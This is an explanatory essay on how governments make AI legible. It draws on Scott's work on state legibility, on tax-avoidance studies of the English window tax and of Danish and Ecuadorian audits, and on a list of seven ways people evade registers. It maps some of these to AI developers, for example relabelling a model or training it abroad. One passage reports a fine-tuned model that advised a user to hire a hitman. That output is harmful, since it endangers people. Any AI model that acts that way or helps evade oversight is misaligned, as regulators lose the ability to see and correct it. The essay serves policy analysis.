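# Legibility and AI oversight: what governments need to see, and how AI activity escapes their view

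## What does it mean for AI to be legible to a government?

Legibility is the degree to which an authority can identify, count and compare the people, things or acts it wants to govern. The word got this meaning from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments used censuses, maps and surnames to know their subjects. Legibility matters for AI because a government can apply a rule about AI only to the systems and companies it can find.

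As of about mid-2025, a US official who wanted to know which powerful AI models were in use in the country had no register to consult. Other products do have registers. Cars have identification numbers and are registered with motor vehicle departments, pesticide makers register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, and medical device makers register theirs with the Food and Drug Administration. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) found that the only US registrations that touch AI were the ordinary business registration of companies and the registration of products, such as medical devices, that happen to contain AI. (China, Hadfield notes, does register algorithms and chatbots.) A business registration gives the official a company's name and an address for serving legal papers. It doesn't include which models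 the company has trained, how capable they are or who uses them, and for that the official depends largely on what the company chooses to publish.

### Surnames, fields and forests

Scott's argument starts from the difference between what locals and outsiders need to know. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's summary of the book, gives the example of a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because each name tells locals where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher can't tell from the name which road is meant. The state therefore calls this one Route 77.

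Surnames did for people roughly what the number does for the road. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Neighbours could identify someone by a given name plus a trade or a father's name, but a tax collector from elsewhere needed more. When Florence set out in 1427 to record the names, wealth and land of its inhabitants, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Surnames were rarer farther from the officials who wanted them. Later governments ordered people to have one, as Austria did with its Jewish subjects in 1787.

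Land was harder, because what the state wanted to write down did not always exist. A cadastral map shows every plot together with the owner who owes tax on it. On a large Norwegian farm, however, each household held a share of the farm's value and no particular piece of ground. In the Russian village of Novoselok a household might work ten or fifteen scattered strips, which the villagers reshuffled from time to time as families grew or shrank. The villagers found this simple enough. A surveyor could not turn it into a list of owners, and the government's solution, in the land reforms of the early twentieth century, was to change the village. Seventeen separate farmsteads replaced the strips, each with an identifiable owner whom the state could assess. (In many other places, Scott adds, farmers consolidated their land on paper and went on working the strips as before.)

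The forests of Prussia and Saxony are Scott's fullest case. In the late eighteenth century the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree and worked out the count from the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size, and officials could use their tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest without leaving the office. Foresters went on to plant forests that matched the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. The first generation of trees, which took up to eighty years to mature, grew very well, but the second did worse because clearing away the underbrush and dead wood had driven out insects, birds and mammals on which the soil depended. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent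 over two or three generations of pure spruce. Long before that, peasants had lost the grazing, food and medicines they got from the forest.

Scott compares such records to abridged maps. They show only the parts of life that interest officials, who can use the force of law to remake the rest to fit. The records often leave out the knowledge that made the original arrangements work. Factory production, for example, can depend so heavily on unwritten habits and improvisation that employees in a work-to-rule strike can nearly halt it by following every written rule to the letter.

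Scott sees good uses for records as well as bad ones. An illegible society, he writes, hinders any effective intervention by the state, "whether the purpose of that intervention is plunder ...". A network of reporting hospitals let the US Centers for Disease Control discover Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under Nazi occupation, drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews. Its sources included an exceptionally thorough population register. The map guided the round-ups, and the Nazis eventually deported sixty-five thousand of the city's Jews. Scott comments that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them. He holds that the great planned disasters of the twentieth century, such as Soviet collectivisation, required legibility combined with three other things: an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state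 willing to force the plan through, and a society too weak to resist.

### Transparency, surveillance and interpretability

Legibility concerns what the authority can see, whereas public transparency concerns what everyone can see. Tax returns, for example, are legible to the government but not visible to the public. Hadfield relies on this distinction in proposing a register of advanced AI models whose contents the government would keep confidential.

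Legibility can grow into surveillance. A register typically records that a thing exists and who is responsible for it, whereas surveillance tracks what people do. Jin (2022), in *Producing "Legibility"*, describes a police station in northwestern China whose population system combines data on buildings, residents, businesses and individual mobility, so that the police can learn any resident's location and movements. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that states themselves have a reason to limit what they see, because past some point more visibility erodes the consent and trust their capacity depends on. For AI, the practical question is whether an official needs to know only that a bank runs a certain model or also what the bank's staff type into it.

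Interpretability means understanding how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. This is different from knowing which models exist and who is running them. A government could have a complete list of the models in its country without understanding any of them, and a laboratory could study a model in detail and still not know who else was running it.

### How political scientists measure legibility

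Scott argued from cases, which don't measure how legible a given country is. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, derived a measure from census data. (They called the concept "state presence" then; their published article of 2017 calls it legibility.) People who often deal with a state know their exact age, because schools, armies and polling stations ask for it and birth certificates record it. People who seldom deal with one have to guess, and their guesses cluster on ages ending in 0 and 5. The method doesn't require knowing the true ages, because a true age distribution is fairly smooth, so spikes at round numbers indicate guessing.

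To put a number on the spikes, Lee and Zhang use an index that the demographer Myers devised in 1940. It starts from how often reported ages end in each digit. A single count would favour the low digits, since some people die between 70 and 79, so the procedure repeats the count over ten overlapping age ranges (20 to 79, 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88) and adds up the results. If everyone reports correctly, each final digit should now take about 10 percent. With $p_d$ as the percentage of ages that end in digit $d$, the index is

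$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9} |p_d - 10|$$

which is 0 when there is no rounding and 90 when every reported age ends in the same digit. Switzerland's census of 2000 scores 0.154 and the French census of 2006 scores 0.315. Sierra Leone's census of 2004 scores 22.07, which means that at least 22 percent of people misstated their age. It is "at least" because errors can cancel. If people in their twenties guess odd numbers and people in their thirties guess even ones, the score stays low although hardly anyone knows their age.

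The index is best read as a rough indicator of the state's reach. Scores are better where more parents register births, with a correlation of −0.72 across 49 countries. But the correlation with literacy is slightly stronger, at −0.77 across 66 countries, so schooling might explain much of the pattern. *Rethinking age heaping* (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, 2022) found that education explained little of the variation in nineteenth-century Italy, which counts against the simplest version of that concern, but the paper also raises others. Census takers may make up ages themselves, and culture also affects the scores. Chinese censuses from 1953 to 1982 recorded ages very accurately even among illiterate villagers, and one explanation is that people remembered the zodiac animal of their birth year. Rounding was common in Xinjiang, where the Uighur population attached little importance to birthdays.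 Other researchers have looked for different indicators. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020), for instance, studied the efforts that states make to collect and process information.

Even if it is rough, the measure does track what governments manage to do. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) used Lee and Zhang's later data on more than 120 countries and found that more legible states collected more tax between 1980 and 2010, even after allowing for other likely causes. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe, 2025) concludes that taxation needs enforcement as well as information. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the Napoleonic land survey in France, argues that in unstable political conditions the benefits of information may not reach beyond the local level. AI oversight, too, is better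 judged by the accuracy of a government's records than by their length, as was the case with Sierra Leone's census.

### What an official would be counting

Scott observes that officials who want to count anything must first choose a unit, then sort each case under it, then add up the cases. With AI, the difficulty starts with choosing the unit. An invented example will show why and introduce the terms.

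Suppose a company called Alder makes a language model called Heron. Heron is a large neural network that turns text into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result back into text. In *training*, the process that produces Heron, Alder's computers work through an enormous body of text and, by trial and error, adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the network is good at predicting the next word. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run Heron. The computing power needed to train and run it is called *compute*. People in the field count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

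*Inference* is running the finished model to get answers. Alder can keep the weights to itself and sell *hosted access*, in which a customer's software sends a question over the internet to Alder's machines and gets an answer back. The software does this through an application programming interface, or API, which is how developers offer Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. If Alder instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, Heron is an *open-weight model*. A hospital might download Heron and run it in its own server room, which is *local inference*. The hospital might also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as the hospital's discharge letters, to change how it behaves. The result is a *derivative model*.

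While Heron is available only through Alder's machines, the official could record it as one model, and Alder's customer accounts would show who has access. Once the hospital has a copy, its use of Heron doesn't appear in those accounts. If the hospital then fine-tunes its copy, it is not obvious whether the result is still Heron or a new model, so the official may not know how many models to record. Fine-tuning can change a model substantially. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on examples of insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

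### Why older AI was easier to see

Hadfield argues that most AI systems were highly legible to the state before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Developers built each one for a narrow purpose, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or predicting which borrowers would default, typically by training a network on labelled examples. A known bank or device maker then put the system into a product or process that an agency already supervised, so officials could find the AI through their existing oversight. The European Commission's first proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, followed the pattern of product safety law and sorted systems by their use.

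Hadfield names three features of the newer models that upset this arrangement. One is that they are general-purpose, with no apparent limit to what people can do with them or build on top of them. A list of uses would therefore never be complete, and Hadfield concludes that governments may need to regulate the model itself, much as they regulate electricity and not just the appliances that run on it.

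AI systems are also poorly understood. Engineers can trace a failure in an aircraft's autopilot to lines of code that a person wrote, but no person wrote the operations inside a language model. Nor can anyone reliably predict which abilities will appear as developers make models larger. This ignorance differs from the official's. A government that does not know who runs Heron could ask Alder, but requiring disclosure will not reveal how Heron will behave in a new setting if Alder does not know.

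The remaining feature is secrecy, since trade secret law and confidentiality agreements cover much of what developers do know. Independent testing and patents, two usual ways of learning about a technology, reveal little about the most advanced models. Regulators could always buy a car and crash it, and patents have historically required inventors to publish how their technology works. But a tester who questions an AI model through an API cannot easily tell whether the developer has changed it since, or even which model replied. Building a comparable model to study costs tens of millions of dollars or more, which most universities cannot afford. Open weights only partly help, because many developers who publish them still withhold their methods and training data.

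A government can do more about secrecy than about the other features, because someone already has the knowledge. Secrecy also affects the largest dispute in the field, which is over whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe that it does and that governments should act at once. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, thinks this is ridiculous. A government trying to decide who is right would want evidence on how the most capable models behave, and much of the existing evidence belongs to the companies that build those models.

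## What does the history of taxation show about seeing and hiding?

Tax officials have always dealt with people who know more than they do and who gain by hiding it. AI regulators are in much the same position. But tax records go back much further, and economists have used them to measure how people respond when an authority changes what it looks at.

### Hearths and windows

In 1662 Charles II imposed a tax of two shillings on every hearth and stove in England and Wales. Hearths were a *proxy* for a household's wealth, meaning something easier to count that stands in for something hard to count. Counting them was still not very easy, because the assessors had to go inside. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) describes great resentment of these "chimney-men" and their intrusion into the home.

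William III's window tax of 1696 avoided the problem because an assessor could count windows from the street, without the householder's cooperation or a right of entry. The king meant the tax to be temporary, but Parliament kept it until 1851. An official who could learn about AI models only by visiting the companies that make them would be closer to the chimney-men than to the window-tax assessors.

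Windows were easier to see than hearths, but economists disagreed about how well they indicated wealth. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for ten pounds might have more windows than a London house renting for five hundred, so the poorer occupant would pay more tax. Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890, thought the number of windows was a reasonable index of how expensively a household lived. People also disagreed about what counted as a window. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of a coal cellar, and in 1850 people were still asking the Chancellor of the Exchequer for a definition.

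### The tenth window

A *threshold* is a line in a rule above which duties begin. In 1747 Parliament set three thresholds for the window tax. The occupant of a house with nine windows or fewer owed nothing. The rate was sixpence (6d) per window for houses with 10 to 14 windows, ninepence for those with 15 to 19, and a shilling (12d) for those with 20 or more. Each rate applied to every window in the house, not just those above the threshold, so the tenth window added 60d (five shillings) to the bill and the eleventh added only 6d. The average income was a little under £20 a year, so 60d was more than four days' income.

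Economists call a jump of this kind a *notch*. To see whether people avoided the notches, Oates and Schwab collected local tax records for 496 homes from 1747 to 1757. The table sets the tax beside the share of homes with each number of windows. (It leaves out a separate duty of two shillings on every house.)

| Windows | Window tax | Added by the last window | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |
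| 9 | 0 | 0 | 18.8% |
| 10 | 60d | 60d | 4.2% |
| 13 | 78d | 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 84d | 6d | 17.7% |
| 15 | 135d | 51d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 162d | 9d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 171d | 9d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 240d | 69d | 1.0% |

The spikes at 9, 14 and 19 are examples of *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Bunching is useful evidence of tax avoidance because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to it. Without the tax, there is no obvious reason for houses with nine windows to be more than four times as common as houses with eight or ten.

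Some people did cross the line, and it is possible to work out who. A household that went above nine windows had to pay 6d on each of the first nine, or 54d in all, before it gained anything. If $v_i$ is what the household would pay each year to have window number $i$ and $c$ is the window's ordinary yearly cost, then having $n$ windows (up to 14) was better than stopping at nine only if

$$\sum_{i=10}^{n}(v_i - c - 6) > 54.$$

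Suppose each extra window was worth 20d a year more than it cost, or 14d after the tax on that window. Three extra windows would bring in 42d, too little to justify having more than nine, and four would bring in 56d, just enough. A family with room for twelve windows would therefore stop at nine, and a family with room for thirteen would have all thirteen. When Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households choosing under a similar schedule, none chose 10, 11, 15 or 16 windows.

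In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, at a shilling per window. If the tax explained the bunching, the spike should have moved to seven. In a sample of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. Only 5.1 percent had six and 2.9 percent had eight. The comparison is imperfect because most of the earlier homes were in Ludlow, a market town in Shropshire, and the later ones were in Wiltshire and Hampshire. But the historian Dorothy George found the same behaviour across England and Wales. When Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

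The tax also harmed people who avoided it. A household that bricked up its tenth window paid the government nothing but had a darker house. In the simulation, such losses came to about 13 percent of the revenue raised, a figure Oates and Schwab offer only as an order of magnitude. The worst effects were on health. The government taxed a city tenement as a single house and billed the landlord, so the person who decided to block the windows often didn't live there. After typhus broke out in Carlisle in 1781 and killed 52 people, the physician John Heysham traced it to a house where six poor families lived with every window they could do without bricked up. One doctor's opinion from that period is weak evidence about the cause of an epidemic, but medical officers as a group petitioned Parliament in 1846 to abolish the tax as harmful to health, and the damage eventually led to its repeal.

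### Changed houses or changed reports

A spike just below a threshold shows that someone adjusted something, but not whether they changed the thing itself or only the record of it. Oates and Schwab mention the height records of French conscripts, in which there are too few men just above the army's minimum of 1.57 metres and too many just below it. Men cannot make themselves shorter, so the likely explanation is false measurement. Householders in England could lower their window tax either by having fewer windows or by deceiving the assessor. Before 1747 they commonly boarded up windows until the assessor had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room and passed it off as a store, and some assessors took bribes. The act of 1747 set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that a householder reopened without telling the surveyor, at least twenty times the yearly tax on it. Oates and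 Schwab argue that evasion fell sharply afterwards, so they start their count in that year. Their figures probably reflect the windows that houses really had, but they can't inspect the houses as they were then to confirm it.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) could do something close to that in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, working with the Danish tax agency on a random sample of about 42,800 people: 25,020 employees (a group that included pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people. The agency picked half of them at random and audited their 2006 income line by line, without warning them before they filed. It did not audit the other half, even when a return looked suspicious. The audits used a fifth of the agency's auditing resources that year. The researchers had each audited person's return as filed and as corrected, so they could compare the bunching in the two.

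The results differed by type of income. In 2006 the top rate of Danish income tax began at 318,700 kroner, where the tax on each further krone rose from 49 to 62 percent. Almost five times as many self-employed people declared an income right around that point as declared one slightly higher or lower. After the auditors' corrections this spike was smaller but still there, so some people had misreported their income and others had legally arranged it to fall near the threshold. Income from shares had its own threshold, where the spike was about ten times as high as the level around it, and the audits hardly changed it. Tax inspectors attributed that spike to owners of private companies, who can decide how large a dividend to pay themselves. An AI regulator who found many models just under a training-compute threshold would need a similar check before concluding that developers had lied.

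### Reports from employers and banks

The main purpose of the Danish experiment was to explain why people pay tax at all. In the standard economic model, a person who hides income compares the tax saved with the risk of being caught. Let $p$ be the chance of detection and $\theta$ the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax. Someone who cares only about money on average should hide another krone as long as

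$$p\,(1+\theta) < 1.$$

Denmark audits about 4.2 percent of tax returns. If that were the total chance of getting caught, only a fine of nearly 23 times the evaded tax would deter someone who weighed just the expected financial gain, and the agency seldom fines anyone. By this calculation, Danes should cheat constantly. Many researchers had concluded that conscience or social pressure holds people back.

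Kleven and colleagues had a less flattering explanation, that most Danes have little opportunity to evade tax. The law requires employers, banks and pension funds to report what they pay each person to the tax agency. This is *third-party reporting*, information about a regulated party that someone else supplies. The agency has most of these records by the end of January, and in March it sends people a return with the figures already filled in. If someone replaces their salary with a lower figure, the return contradicts the employer's record and an automated check will catch the mismatch. For this income, the probability of detection $p$ is close to 1, whatever the audit rate.

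The audit results fit this explanation. People had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and about 37 percent of the income that they were responsible for reporting themselves. Self-reported income was only 5 percent of the total but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that the auditors found. The overall evasion rate was 1.8 percent.

The 37 percent looks large because it is a share of *net* self-reported income, in which earnings and deductions nearly cancel out, leaving a small base. For positive items alone, such as earnings, the rate was 15.8 percent without third-party reporting, still far above the 0.2 percent with it. Both self-reported figures, 37 and 15.8 percent, are too low by an unknown amount, because auditors can't find everything, and unrecorded cash is the hardest to find.

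The self-employed offer a partial test of whether evasion depends on how income is reported or on the sort of person who earns it, since a contractor's clients sometimes report what they paid. They hid 11.6 percent of the business income that only they reported and 0.9 percent of the business income that someone else reported too. Personal characteristics seemed to matter much less. Gender, age, marriage, church membership, home ownership and type of employer explained about 2 percent of the variation in which returns the auditors corrected, while the presence and size of self-reported income, together with the agency's automatic warning flags, explained about 17 percent.

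Nobody assigned third-party reporting at random, so the comparison can't prove that it caused the honesty. But in the experiment's second year, the agency sent randomly chosen employees a letter warning that it would audit them, either for certain or with a 50 percent chance. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, reports that the letters and the earlier audits changed how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on the income they declared that third parties also reported. This is what one would expect if people were hiding almost none of their third-party-reported income.

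The method also depends on the third party having no reason to join in the evasion. A large company with proper accounts can't easily agree with thousands of employees to understate their pay, while a small firm that deals in cash sometimes can. The method can't work without a third party, and a hospital that runs its own copy of an AI model may not have one.

### What firms did when one number was checked

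Conditions in Denmark favour this kind of enforcement. *How can Scandinavians tax so much?* (2014) lists three policies that help explain the region's high taxes: wide third-party reporting, broad tax bases, and generous subsidies for things that make it easier to work. Ecuador tried third-party reporting under harder conditions.

Ecuadorian firms that want to deduct purchases from their tax must list what they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can estimate a firm's sales by adding up what all its customers say they bought from it. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that 24 percent of company tax returns declared less revenue than this estimate, which leaves out most cash sales to the public. The authority hardly used the information until 2011. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct returns for 2008, 2009 and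 2010 that declared less than the estimate.

Most firms did nothing. Between 11 and 19 percent in each round filed a corrected return. About 7 percent of the emails bounced, but the larger reason was probably that firms saw little risk in ignoring them. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand, and it had chosen email because hand delivery cost too much. Unlike the Danish agency, which could act on a mismatch when it found one, Ecuador's authority had information about most of these firms that it couldn't readily use.

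The firms that did answer offset most of their added revenue by declaring higher costs. In a sample notice, the authority had calculated a firm's revenue as $255,300, while the firm had declared $190,500, a gap of $64,800. Firms that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap, which here would be about $60,000. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of new revenue, or about $58,000. Ecuador taxes profit, meaning revenue minus costs, and the firm's profit would have gone up by only about $2,400. At the tax rate of 25 percent, the authority would have collected less than one cent for each dollar of revenue it had found missing.

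This is *substitution*, in which people move misreporting, or the activity itself, from a part that the authority watches to a part that it doesn't. Moving profits to a tax haven is another form. The authority could check sales against customers' lists, but its information on costs was incomplete, so only a full audit could show whether an added cost was real. The firms seem to have understood this, because the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is very hard to verify.

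Carrillo and colleagues had no control group, although firms that received no notice almost never amended their returns in the same months. They also considered whether the notices had prompted careless firms to correct honest mistakes, but that is hard to believe of the 28 percent of notified firms that had first declared no revenue. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, however. A firm that wants to look small on paper has a reason to leave out costs as well as sales, and 5 percent of returns with tax to pay listed lower costs than the firm's suppliers had reported. The 96 cents therefore doesn't measure fraud, but it does show how little an authority may gain from checking revenue without checking costs. An AI rule that verified which models a company releases, but took the company's word about the models it uses only internally, would leave a similar gap.

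The wording of the notices also mattered. In the notices about 2008, the authority told firms they had declared too little but gave no figure. Only 6 percent of responding firms matched the authority's number, and those that raised their declared revenue did so by 36 cents per dollar of the gap. The later notices included the figure, and 36 percent of responding firms matched it exactly. The estimate was a minimum, since it missed most cash sales. By stating it, the authority got larger corrections, but it also revealed how much it knew and therefore how little each firm could safely declare.

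### Coltan and gold

In the studies so far, people moved around a fixed authority, but authorities can move too. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas and militias, foreign-backed forces and army units all levied illegal taxes. The region produces two valuable minerals, coltan (an ore used in electronics) and gold, and gold is much easier for miners to hide. A worker digs roughly 20 kilograms of coltan a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighs between 0.1 and 10 grams, and some miners swallow it to get it past the armed men.

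The prices of coltan and gold both rose sharply for reasons unrelated to the Congo. In 2000, buyers expected the PlayStation 2 console to need a lot of coltan, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for safe investments. Sánchez de la Sierra's team reconstructed the history of 411 mining sites and the 239 villages that supplied them, year by year from 1995 to 2013. The surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed households privately, and compared their answers with those of local elders and mine workers.

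When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, blocked the road out and took a share of each load. Roadblocks were of little use for taxing gold, so when its price rose, the groups sold work permits at the gold mines instead, because miners are easier to see than gold nuggets. They also settled in the villages where the miners' families spent the money, taxed each adult and each seller in the food market, and set up offices to collect the taxes. A doubling of the US gold price raised an index of armed groups' settlement and protection in the villages by a third of a standard deviation. A doubling of the coltan price raised a similar index at the mines by about half as much, mostly at mines near an airstrip, from which traders could fly the ore out.

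These data come from people's memories, sometimes of events more than a decade earlier. The two booms also happened at different times and involved different groups. Army units were absent during the coltan boom but common during the gold boom, and leaving them out of the analysis weakens the result for gold. The difference between the minerals probably explains much of the pattern, but the identity of the groups explains some of it.

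Taxing hidden wealth took far more administration. One militia, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It held a census in every village to collect its monthly tax on each person and issued tokens as proof of payment, much as the Belgian colonial state had done. Conversely, when the price of coltan rose, armed groups dismantled some of the tax offices and courts they had run in the coltan villages, because they could get more from a roadblock with less work. Sánchez de la Sierra sees a parallel in Europe, where England could raise much of its revenue from overseas trade at the ports, while France had to tax transactions in the interior and built a larger apparatus of tolls, poll taxes and officials to do it. The earliest states also often began with simple taxes on output that anyone could see.

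AI resembles both minerals. The machines that train a large model fill buildings, so they are hard to hide, more like coltan, while the finished weights are a file that someone can copy and carry away. If officials can't follow the copies, they may turn to the places where people use them, as the armed groups did with gold. Officials would then have to keep records on hospitals, firms and private individuals as well as on a few developers.

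## Why do people evade registers and surveillance, and why do they sometimes sign up?

English householders who wanted to pay less window tax changed what the assessor could see, but they did not move. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), James C. Scott argues that people in the uplands of Southeast Asia chose where and how to live so that no assessor could reach them. These uplands, which scholars call Zomia, cover about 2.5 million square kilometres from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India. About 100 million people live there, including the Akha, Hmong, Karen and Wa.

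### Out of reach in the hills

The valley kingdoms took slaves and wanted taxes, soldiers and labourers. Scott argues that for some two thousand years people escaped these demands by going uphill, and that much of what outsiders saw as backwardness in the hills was a way of staying free. Steep country slowed armies and tax collectors, and families who cleared new fields every few years could leave when officials came. Their crops were also harder to seize. Paddy rice ripens all at once above ground, so a collector who arrives at harvest time can see it and take it. Cassava can stay in the ground for up to two years and has to be dug up. Scott suggests that even the lack of writing in many hill societies helped to keep states at a distance.

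Historians accept part of this. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) quotes the historian Victor Lieberman as agreeing that hill peoples made their own societies in response to the kingdoms below. Historians disagree about how much of that response was escape. Some hill groups were vassals of valley rulers and took up Buddhism and writing from them, while others avoided all unnecessary contact. Jelle Wouters (2011), writing about northeastern India, found that the wealth of the plains regularly drew hill people down to raid villages or to settle. Michael Leadbetter and Wayan Jarrah Sastrawan (2023) argue in *Do mountains kill states?* that highlanders also founded cities and states, which is hard to reconcile with a culture built around avoiding states.

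Shifting cultivation suits steep, thinly populated land under any government, so the fact that hill farmers practised it doesn't show that they were hiding. Upland life did make people hard to tax, but Scott has a weaker case that they chose it for that reason. It also shields people from the state less than it once did. In a text published by HKW, a Berlin cultural centre, Scott argues that only the modern state has had the resources to bring such places under its rule, and that governments of every political kind have spent at least the past century doing so.

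People who can't leave can resist quietly. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott studied about seventy families in a Malaysian rice village where irrigation and a second yearly harvest had upset the old arrangements. Poor villagers worked slowly, pilfered, pretended not to understand and complied only in appearance. They seldom protested openly. Quiet resistance needs no leader or organisation, and outsiders find it hard to distinguish from ordinary inefficiency. The Ecuadorian firms that didn't respond to an emailed tax notice might have been resisting, or they might not have read it.

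### Seven kinds of evasion

*A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (Marx, 2009) restates a list of twelve ways people respond to surveillance, which the sociologist Gary Marx first published in a 2003 article. The title refers to people who tried to beat a lie detector by stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe, until examiners told them to take their shoes off. According to the list, people find out whether anyone is watching, avoid watched places, follow someone else through a checkpoint, substitute another person's result, distort a result, block information, mask who they are, break the equipment, refuse, explain away a bad result, collude with the watchers, or watch them in return. Marx drew the list from examples and did not count cases, so it can't show which responses are common.

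Someone who avoids all data collection also gives up many forms of credit and insurance, as Brunton and Nissenbaum point out in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*. They recommend *obfuscation*, producing misleading data that resemble the real data and make the real data harder to use. The browser extension TrackMeNot, for example, sends out fake searches along with the user's own. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the *Yale Law Journal*, objects that obfuscation gives people at most second-best privacy, and that rules making companies handle their data safely would protect them better. The powerful use obfuscation too. One of Brunton and Nissenbaum's examples is lawyers who hand over huge numbers of documents in the hope of hiding the one that matters, and a large company could do the same to a regulator.

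For someone trying to stay off a register, or to appear on it as something else, the methods come down to seven:

- *Conceal*: keep the thing out of sight, as hill farmers could with crops that stayed underground.
- *Divide*: split one thing into several that each fall below a threshold. Under a US law of 1970, banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers began to make several smaller deposits instead. Congress made this a crime in 1986.
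- *Relabel*: describe the thing as something else, as English householders did when they passed off a living room as a store.
- *Move*: go where the authority can't follow. The historian C. A. Bayly, in the foreword to *Registration and Recognition* (Breckenridge and Szreter, 2012), describes how African farmers before colonial rule could pack up and disappear if they disliked a local ruler's terms.
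- *Borrow an identity*: appear under a name or document that belongs to someone else, or to nobody. A chapter by Andrew MacDonald in the same book deals with the forgers and identity thieves of the Indian Ocean whose frauds helped give rise to South Africa's immigration controls between the 1890s and the 1920s.
- *Flood with noise*: supply so much material that nobody can find what matters. Marx mentions protesters at a Republican meeting in New York who sent more text messages than the police could respond to.
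- *Refuse*: openly decline to comply. In the 1950s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, would not give the state of Alabama its membership lists, and in 1958 the Supreme Court upheld its refusal.

Marx's twelve moves don't include dividing, probably because they mostly concern cameras, searches and tests, which examine one person at a time and have no size threshold. The list of seven leaves out bribery, which needs a dishonest official as well as an unwilling subject. It also doesn't separate justified evasion from unjustified. Members of the NAACP in Alabama had good reason to fear for their jobs and safety if the state learned their names, while someone who splits up cash deposits may be hiding a crime. Most of the seven have obvious equivalents in AI. For example, a developer could describe a new model as an update to an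 old one, or train it in another country.

Authorities respond with countermeasures, which Marx groups into better technology, uncertainty, the use of several methods at once, and new rules and penalties. Tax officials had used at least three of these. Denmark's random audits created uncertainty, its third-party reporting added a second method of checking, and the English fine for reopening a window was a new penalty. Marx expects neither side to gain a lasting advantage, but some countermeasures last longer than others. Cycling's anti-doping authorities used to test for particular substances, so they could miss a new drug. In 2008 they adopted a "biological passport", a profile of each rider built from repeated tests. They check for departures from this profile, so they no longer need to know in advance which drug to look for.

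### Records that people wanted

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister, ordered English parishes to record baptisms, marriages and burials, partly, he said, to prevent disputes over age, descent and inheritance. Szreter argues in *The right of registration* that ordinary people came to value the registers because they helped them prove claims to inheritance and poor relief. Around 1600 Parliament made each parish support its poor out of local taxes, and from 1662 further laws set out which parish was responsible for whom. When two parishes argued over a pauper, the register was sometimes enough to settle the dispute. The system worked even though at most a fifth of men and a tenth of women could read in 1540, and Szreter concludes that poor countries today could afford a registration system too.

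Szreter goes further and credits the registers, together with poor relief and cheap local courts, with helping England to industrialise first. That is much harder to establish, since England differed from its neighbours in many ways. But Szreter, writing for History & Policy (2013), also thinks the government probably set up the registers partly to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. Hindle's *Technologies of identification under the Old Poor Law* describes how parish officials labelled and sorted paupers, for example by issuing licences to beg. Because the law required the registers, their history shows people using a record but doesn't show them choosing to be in one.

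Sometimes the people who object to a register are not the people it lists. In the 1850s the British authorities in Bengal tried to make landlords register their tenants. The *Hindoo Patriot*, a newspaper that supported the landlords, protested that registration was "not a custom of the country". In the British Caribbean, registers of slaves gave abolitionists evidence against the illegal slave trade. Like Scott, Bayly thinks registration can serve welfare or oppression, and the same register can serve both in turn. After apartheid, South Africa could pay child support grants and pensions quickly because the apartheid government had built a population register.

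### Paying firms to register

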